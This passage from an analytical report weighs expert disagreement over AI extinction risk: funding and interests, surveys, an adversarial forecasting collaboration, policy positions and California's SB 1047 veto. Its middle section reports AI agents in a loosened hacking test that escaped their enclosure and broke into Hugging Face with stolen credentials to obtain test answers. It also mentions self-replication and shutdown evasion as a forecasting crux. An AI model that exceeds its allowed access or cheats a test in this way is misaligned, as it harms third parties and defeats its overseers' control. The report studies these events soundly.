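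Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which had just invested $4 billion in Anthropic. He therefore has duties to a large shareholder in one of the companies whose warnings he distrusts.

Much of the money on the other side is philanthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, the year before the centre published its statement on extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, co-founded the foundation and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun drew attention to the marriage and said that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push". He was referring to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most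 good with a given sum and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Amodei denies being an adherent.

In early 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and opposes the political funds backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Fortune. Leading the Future had announced five times as much for the opposite side. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on US lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, but these totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and do not show what they asked for.

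Some interests are not financial. In a discussion of one of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, a superforecaster said that if people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history. Sceptics may find it unpleasant to admit that their life's work is dangerous.

### Why an interest does not refute an argument

A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to take his word. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Ng's one in 10 million are both personal judgements, so a legislator has good reason to ask what each man gains if people believe him. By Goldman's reasoning, the word of someone who would say the same thing whether or not it was true adds no evidence, but that doesn't make the claim false. Ignoring everything Anthropic says about extinction would therefore give a legislator no reason to think the risk is lower.

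When other people can check an argument, it matters less who makes it. Anyone who can run a test can check LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan well. Hinton's argument about intermediate aims would be just as sound or unsound if it came from a philosopher with no financial interests.

Interested parties can still distort what the public hears. If a company publishes only the studies that suit it, the overall picture may be misleading even if each study is sound. Correcting this requires looking for the unpublished studies, which usually takes access to the company's records.

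### Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who had published on machine learning or worked in it, and received 111 replies. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who agreed with that statement also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe was overstated, and that developers should build highly capable AI soon. Other respondents tended to want more caution and to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

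Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that Russell illustrated with the robot that disables its off switch. Only 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which his own results contradict.) People who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

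His own experiment gives the explanation little support. Each participant read a short passage, which was either a warning about technology, written by Russell or one of two others, or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed afterwards. But the reading took less than five minutes, and 24 of the 111 participants had dropped out by that point, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

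The survey is a weak test of whether company money produces scepticism. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. Judging by Field's percentages, only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain the difference. If salaries caused most of the scepticism, the gap would probably be wider, though companies also fund a good deal of academic research. The roughly eight safety researchers averaged 1.57, but most of them came from the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme on AI safety that also funded the survey.

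### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design or carry out a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. The participants read background papers, argued online and by video call, and revised their forecasts.

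| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

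The concerned group moved by five points and the sceptics hardly at all, and many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent of human beings, whose arrival on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

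The institute asked both groups for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory. The concerned group said that they would worry less if several more years passed without such a demonstration. Questions about AI's economic effects were poor cruxes.

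Even so, the institute calculated that one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points on average. A hypothetical example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20 per cent would rise to 22 per cent after a finding of dangerous abilities and fall to 17 per cent without one. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent would rise to 1 per cent after the finding and fall to about 0.05 per cent without it. Both would become more worried after the finding, but the gap would widen from 19.9 points to 21. Officials who wait for the two sides to agree could therefore miss evidence that has made both more worried.

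A stalemate does not show that either side was arguing in bad faith. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the 2022 tournament. Scientists also have difficulty resolving disagreements on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

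The result applies only indirectly to the Turing laureates. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with no AI company to protect, and the institute chose them because they already thought the risk was low. Their persistence shows that people can reject the case for extinction risk after hearing it at length, even with no financial reason to do so. For both groups, whether their peers changed their minds was a highly informative crux, so some of these forecasts probably depend on what friends and colleagues think.

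### One break-in, several readings

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a chance to see whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about their implications. OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions for its hacking test. The agents found an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen login details. No human told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *The machine that picked its own lock*, which cites Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI had deliberately left one of the three models without some of the usual corrective training.

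In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, observers told Booth (2026) that the incident was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. The damage was limited, but Booth pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. Abbass, who thinks AI is controllable, was troubled that the agents had also exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems.

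LeCun, who blamed the enclosures, also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked and had not gone rogue.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, saw "primarily a public-relations story", arguing in Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI calls its technology dangerous so that people will think it powerful and worth investing in. Three months later Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complained that commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's account. He disputed even the words "cheating" and "hacking", on the grounds that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents.

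OpenAI may have called the incident "unprecedented" for publicity, but that cannot explain the incident itself. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Entering another company's servers with stolen passwords is hacking by any ordinary definition. The publicity explanation is also hard to refute, since its supporters could call a disclosure marketing and silence a cover-up.

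Most of the others agree about the facts. The agents were pursuing the goal of the test, nobody had chosen the target for them, and the enclosure failed. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus accepted several of the sceptics' points, including that the agents had not invented their own goal and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped them. He still called the incident a wake-up call, because he expects safeguards to leak and similar incidents to follow.

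LeCun and Bengio could settle part of this dispute by testing predictions. If bad engineering was the whole problem, escapes should become rare once laboratories adopt good security. If capable models can get around good security, escapes should continue even at careful laboratories, and the attempts should become more ingenious. Checking this would require reports of failed escapes as well as successful ones. The Forecasting Research Institute could also ask the same 22 people its questions again, since the sceptics had said that a real demonstration would change their views. However, the attack differs slightly from the one they described because safeguards had been loosened.

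### Telling manufactured doubt from a real dispute

The tobacco companies began to promote doubt after scientists had found strong evidence that smoking was harmful. The surveys show no comparable agreement among AI researchers about extinction, so LeCun is not denying a settled result. OpenAI and Anthropic may profit from the fear of AI, but they did not invent it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

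Private documents are better evidence of bad faith than public statements. Lawsuits revealed what tobacco executives had known, and Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders worrying in 2017 that someone might use AI to create a dictatorship. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that laboratory staff believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The emails and Coxon's statement suggest that the companies' warnings are sincere. But in June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI, whose chief executive was calling for regulation, had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out rivals would be unlikely to do that, but the lobbying also shows that OpenAI's public appeals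 were a poor guide to what it asked of officials.

Experts paid to cast doubt tend to change their opinions to suit their employers. Neither Hinton nor LeCun fits this pattern. Hinton's warnings became louder when he left Google, and LeCun remained sceptical after he left Meta, though his new company also benefits from his views.

Tobacco companies asked for more research without ever saying how much would be enough, and they tried to keep their own evidence secret. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration named findings that would change their minds. The evidence-first camp has been vaguer about what would persuade it, which leaves it open to comparison with the tobacco companies, but its best-known members support compulsory disclosure.

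On this evidence the scientists' dispute is real, and companies and investors are spending money to amplify whichever side suits them. The two charges of bad faith may explain much of the lobbying, but they do not explain the scientists' beliefs. Governments could find out how much of the lobbying they explain by requiring companies to publish the changes they request to each bill and the grants they make to scientists and campaign groups. Ng's charge would look strong if a company that warned of extinction always asked for duties that only a large firm could afford and opposed exemptions for small developers. The comparison with tobacco would be fair if a company publicly dismissed the risk while its staff treated it as serious in internal assessments.

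## Whether disagreement about the risk carries over to policy

When LeCun and Hinton argue in public, they usually argue about both how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and what governments should do about it. A person's answer to the first question does not determine their answer to the second. Someone who fears extinction may still think that a proposed law would make matters worse, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may want strict rules because of cyberattacks or fraud.

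The table sorts people by both answers. "Binding limits" means laws that could stop a company from building or releasing a model, excluding laws that only require disclosure, which several opponents of limits accept.

| | Supports binding limits | Opposes binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the risk is high** | Hinton; Bengio; Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A researcher at a nonprofit, interviewed anonymously in 2025 |
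| **Thinks the risk is low or distant** | Gary Marcus in 2023 | LeCun; Ng; President Trump |

Marcus signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. But he wrote in the same month that he was not immediately worried about superintelligent machines. An anonymous researcher, one of 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), thought it "a big risk factor" that companies might use their strongest models only in-house, but said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines."

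Some people don't fit the table. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities its rows depend on. Li supports regulation in general but opposed SB 1047, so which column she belongs in depends on the bill.

### What experts with different fears agree on

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists to rate 27 measures that the law might require of AI developers. The 76 who replied worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the call for a pause, while the group of his co-author Bommasani wanted a high standard of evidence for costly rules. The specialists judged each measure against four dangers named in the EU's AI Act, and the table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement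 across the four.

| Measure | Share who thought it would reduce the danger |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that force an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Even the red lines won a majority for all four dangers. But Uuk and his co-authors had told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, which removed many of the usual reasons for opposing a rule. Only 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry. None of the four dangers was extinction, and the results group respondents by field, not by how likely they think a catastrophe is. The survey therefore shows agreement across fields, which makes agreement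 between people who disagree about the risk more plausible but does not establish it.

The 25 researchers whom Field and his co-authors interviewed did have to think about enforcement. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, yet the group disagreed about red lines. Almost all favoured some form of transparency. Some doubted that anyone could check whether companies obeyed a red line, or thought that checking would take too much surveillance to justify. One said that the more precisely a government defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to catch. A former employee of a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviewees were not a random sample. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts or recommendations.

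The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in AAAI (2025), reported that 61 per cent of those who answered its questions on ethics and safety chose regulation as a key strategy. (Judging by the percentages, about 160 of the 475 people in the survey answered them.) But 70 per cent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. They did not necessarily all think the risk was small, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that some believed nobody could enforce a halt. And 82 per cent wanted public control of any artificial general intelligence that a private company developed, which would be a substantial intervention.

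In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, before Trump returned to office, both the experts and the American public more often feared that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. But 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 55 per cent had as little confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The experts were far more often excited than concerned about AI, so fear that AI will kill everyone probably explains little of their wish for more regulation.

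In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about both AI risk and policy (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Respondents used sliders to rate how likely each of 18 possible harms was in the next decade or two, and how bad it would be. The harms ranged from biased hiring and lost privacy to terrorist attacks with biological weapons, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Voters rated the harms, including the existential ones, as more likely than the experts did, and they also rated the harms overall as more damaging.

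The survey then asked who should manage most of the risk: companies, national governments, or "international treaties, intergovernmental organizations, and non-governmental organizations". More than half of voters and more than half of experts chose the international option. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the option covers both treaties that limit training and charities that publish guidelines, and respondents could not choose between them. The survey also asked whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters favoured slowing down or pausing much more than experts did. This is consistent with estimates of risk shaping opinions about pace, but experts also earn their living from AI, which could explain the difference. The expert sample was small too. The team emailed 8,000 people and offered $50 for ten minutes' work, but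 only 1.5 per cent took part.

### The common ground between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The clearest agreement came from five people who expect very different futures. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a joint text, which appeared after several rewrites in the magazine Asterisk as Kapoor, Narayanan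 and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The text lists 11 points of agreement. Five are forecasts, for example that AI will be at least as important as the internet. Most of the others concern policy:

- Governments should require developers of the most capable models to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate these models regularly, both during training and at the end of it.
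- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

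They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act on people's values, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

They disagreed mainly about what they called strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought that automated research would make AI improve explosively, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that controls outside the model can provide much of the protection even if alignment fails, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect such controls to fail as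 AI becomes more capable than people.

This last disagreement matters most for legislation, because someone who trusts outside controls has less reason to stop anyone from building a powerful model. None of the 11 points mentions pauses, licences, limits on open models or liability.

The two sides did not compromise on their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, had already explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor had also supported disclosure before they met Kokotajlo's group, so the joint text does not show that they changed their minds about it. The text did produce one useful test, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

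### Measures that depend on the size of the risk

Disclosure can win support from both sides because it costs little and also helps prevent ordinary harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disclosure law costs $100 million and removes 1 per cent of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The law would pay for itself if the chance of the catastrophe were above 0.01 per cent. At Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, the expected saving would be only $100,000, so he would need another reason to support the law, such as catching security flaws.

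A pause has few such side benefits. A one-year worldwide pause that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the same risk would be worth its cost only if the chance of the catastrophe were above 10 per cent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Researchers would therefore divide over this pause even if they agreed about everything else. Similarly, in Field's survey, respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI an average score of 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted AGI built gave it 1.8.

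Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so officials have to decide how much danger is too much. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, preventing one bad release might justify inspecting hundreds of harmless ones. If the likely damage is limited and repairable, it would be cheaper to let companies release their models and penalise them when something goes wrong, as governments do with most software.

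Disagreement about the risk matters more for limits on open models, because nobody can undo a release. If Hinton's estimate is right, each release of a very capable model carries a serious risk, but if LeCun's is right, a ban would prevent almost no harm.

Liability depends on estimates of catastrophic risk only when the potential harm is extreme. A court can make a company pay for fraud without knowing the probability of extinction. But no court could award damages after extinction, and a company worth $50 billion could not pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter companies from taking the worst risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages after smaller accidents that might have become catastrophes, and that developers should have to buy insurance. A judge or insurer would need to estimate how likely the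 catastrophe had been. Payments based on Hinton's estimate could bankrupt a company, while those based on Ng's would be trivial.

### Why people who agree on the risk disagree on policy

When people agree about the risk but disagree about policy, the most common reason is probably that they differ in how much they trust the state. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that if AI became enormously powerful, licensing would hand that power to a few companies and governments. Two people who both put the risk at 10 per cent could read that argument and disagree about whether a regulator would make them safer.

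American politicians show how far opinions about government can shape opinions about AI policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI in most respects, but 84 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans supported regulation in 2023. Expectations about AI's effects may still matter, since the share who thought those effects would be negative up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 per cent between the two surveys, while support for regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent. However, ChatGPT came out between the surveys and could have caused both changes.

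People who fear AI also disagree about open models because they fear different things. In the 2025 interviews, six researchers worried that automated AI research would concentrate power, and half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models private. People who worry about concentrated power may want open models as a counterweight, while those who mainly fear terrorists, or an AI that copies itself, may want the strongest models kept closed.

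Competition with China divides people who agree that superhuman AI could go catastrophically wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay ahead, partly because a comfortable lead would let it slow down when the danger was greatest. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops the race. To choose between them, a government must judge whether China would keep such a treaty and whether inspectors could detect cheating, and specialists in arms control know more about those questions than Hinton or LeCun.

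Objections over costs to small firms are easier to resolve. A start-up founder might accept Bengio's view of the risk and still oppose a bill whose paperwork would ruin his company. An exemption for small developers could win his support without changing his view of the risk.

### What officials can do without settling the dispute

Officials could first test whether each witness's policy views depend on his estimate of the risk by asking which rules he would support if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, and which if it were 0.1 per cent. If LeCun gave the same answer both times, better evidence about the risk would not change his position, and officials should ask him about enforcement or open research instead. If his answer changed, the size of the risk would be the main point to settle.

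Policymakers can pass the measures that Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's groups both support, as several legislatures have begun to do with transparency laws. Hiring technical experts and keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons make sense at almost any estimate of the risk.

Legislators cannot decide on a pause, a licensing system or a ban on open weights without judging how large the risk is. Putting off the decision also has consequences, because companies keep building more capable models in the meantime. A disclosure law might reveal that a model is dangerous without giving anyone the power to stop its release, and legislators would then need to pass a second law. If Kokotajlo is right about how fast AI will improve once it automates AI research, they may not have time to do so.

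## California's SB 1047: opposing letters, the veto and the expert group

In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that proposed a limit of this kind. One of its three sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Much of the bill concerned disclosure, but it also would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and LeCun, Ng and Li opposed it.

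### What the bill required, and of whom

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, became responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold, so at first the bill would probably have applied to none of them.

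The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill's definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It covered catastrophic risk and did not mention extinction, so a legislator could have accepted Ng's estimate of a one in 10 million chance of extinction and still voted for the bill.

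Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers to the state.

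According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an unofficial copy of the bill, the attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages or order a company to stop.

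### The letters and essays of summer 2024

Ng and LeCun attacked the bill from June onwards. LeCun wrote on X that regulation of AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. Ng argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which a customer might put in a blender or a bomb. The comparison works if the model adds little to what a criminal could do anyway, but the bill already excluded harms that the developer had not materially enabled. Ng's analogy fails for a model that could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus. Both objections depended on the risk being small, though Ng's did so less obviously.

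Li's essay appeared in Fortune on 6 August. In it, Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, said almost nothing about how dangerous AI might become. She complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, but she did not say whether a model could cause mass casualties. Her main objections concerned open models, academic research and liability, and some of them do not match the text:

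- **The threshold.** She wrote that the bill regulated models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million to train. In fact a model had to meet both conditions. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, and a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model to exceed it.
- **The "kill switch".** She feared that programmers would stop building on open models that somebody could delete. The Assembly committee had already rejected this reading in June, since the duty to shut down covered only copies that the developer controlled. The June draft was clumsy, because the words "controlled by a developer" qualified copies and modified versions but not the original model. The final text applied them to both, and TIME reported that the version current in August already exempted models outside the developer's control.
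- **Liability.** She wrote that the original developer would be liable when somebody misused a model. The final text made developers liable only if they broke its rules, most of which required reasonable care. But a company that published a model would still have had to allow for cheap modifications by strangers.

The committee's analysis supports Li's worry about liability. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while fine-tuning with about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others could alter so easily.

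The next day Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor. The four professors described the risks, such as attacks on infrastructure and dangerous weapons, as uncertain in nature and timing but "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and thought some could emerge within years. They gave no numerical probability and did not mention extinction.

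Most of the letter defended the bill. The four said that it required no licence, did not make companies strictly liable (liable even when they had taken care) and applied only to models costing more than $100 million. The bill's text supports all of this. They also wrote that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk, which understates the role of the outside auditors.

Hinton, Lessig and their co-signatories argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is weak, because a company pays for tests and audits whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument was that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, so the extra cost would be small. Hinton's and Li's scientific expertise hardly qualifies them to predict whether start-ups will leave California. Lessig was the only signatory with professional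 expertise in the wording of statutes.

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also wrote to Wiener on 7 August. According to CalChamber (2024), the news service of California's chamber of commerce, she argued that the science of AI safety was at a very early stage and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. She also thought the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

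Four days later, Wiener (2024) disagreed in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, telling Lofgren that whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid. The bill's text supports him, but Lofgren had some reason for her impression. The Assembly committee had praised the bill as a framework for facing a loss of control that might end in human extinction, and had cited Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on the 2023 statement. Wiener could point only to a recent draft of federal guidance. He added that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on waiting for completely clear standards.

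Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an essay that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. He corrected her on the shutdown rule but partly agreed with her about open models. He admitted that developers of open models much more advanced than today's would find compliance more than "a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this burden was justified, citing an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that its developer could not withdraw. Both scientists therefore expected the bill to restrict some open models in future, but neither estimated how dangerous those models would be.

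Wiener amended the bill the same day. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, lists the changes. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophe, instead of "reasonable assurance". The amendments also removed the penalty for perjury and a planned state agency for frontier models, and made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent. These changes met part of Li's objection about liability.

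The amendments of 15 August did not satisfy the bill's opponents. The same day, Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They said it created economic risks "with very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also wrote open letters against the bill, mainly out of concern for the open models that academic laboratories use.

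A week later CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter that still objected to the amended bill. The coalition complained that the definition of "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or equally grave harm.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a second press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. An earlier version had passed the Senate by 32 to 1. Opposition had grown over the summer, but legislators who had heard from scientists on both sides still voted for the bill by about three to one.

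### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not name any scientist or mention that scientists disagreed. He rejected the set-aside view, saying he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", which is close to the precaution view. But he insisted that any Californian rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

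He first objected that the bill selected models by computing power and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the public could get "a false sense of security". The bill partly addressed this, because a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. But only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. This is a good reason to widen the bill or pass another one, but it does not justify leaving the largest models without rules in the meantime.

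He also objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. This objection resembles Ng's distinction between technology and its applications. It fits harms such as biased hiring software, but it fits the harms the bill mainly targeted less well, because someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen at home is not using it in an officially high-risk setting.

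Newsom's veto message fits the evidence-first view best. He accepted that the danger might be real but wanted better evidence before imposing costly duties. He also praised bills directed at "specific, known risks". *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) reports that he signed a law the same day requiring the state to assess AI's threat to critical infrastructure, including the possibility of mass casualties. He never said what finding would have persuaded him to sign SB 1047, but his demand for a trajectory analysis implied that he would accept forecasts and would not wait for deaths.

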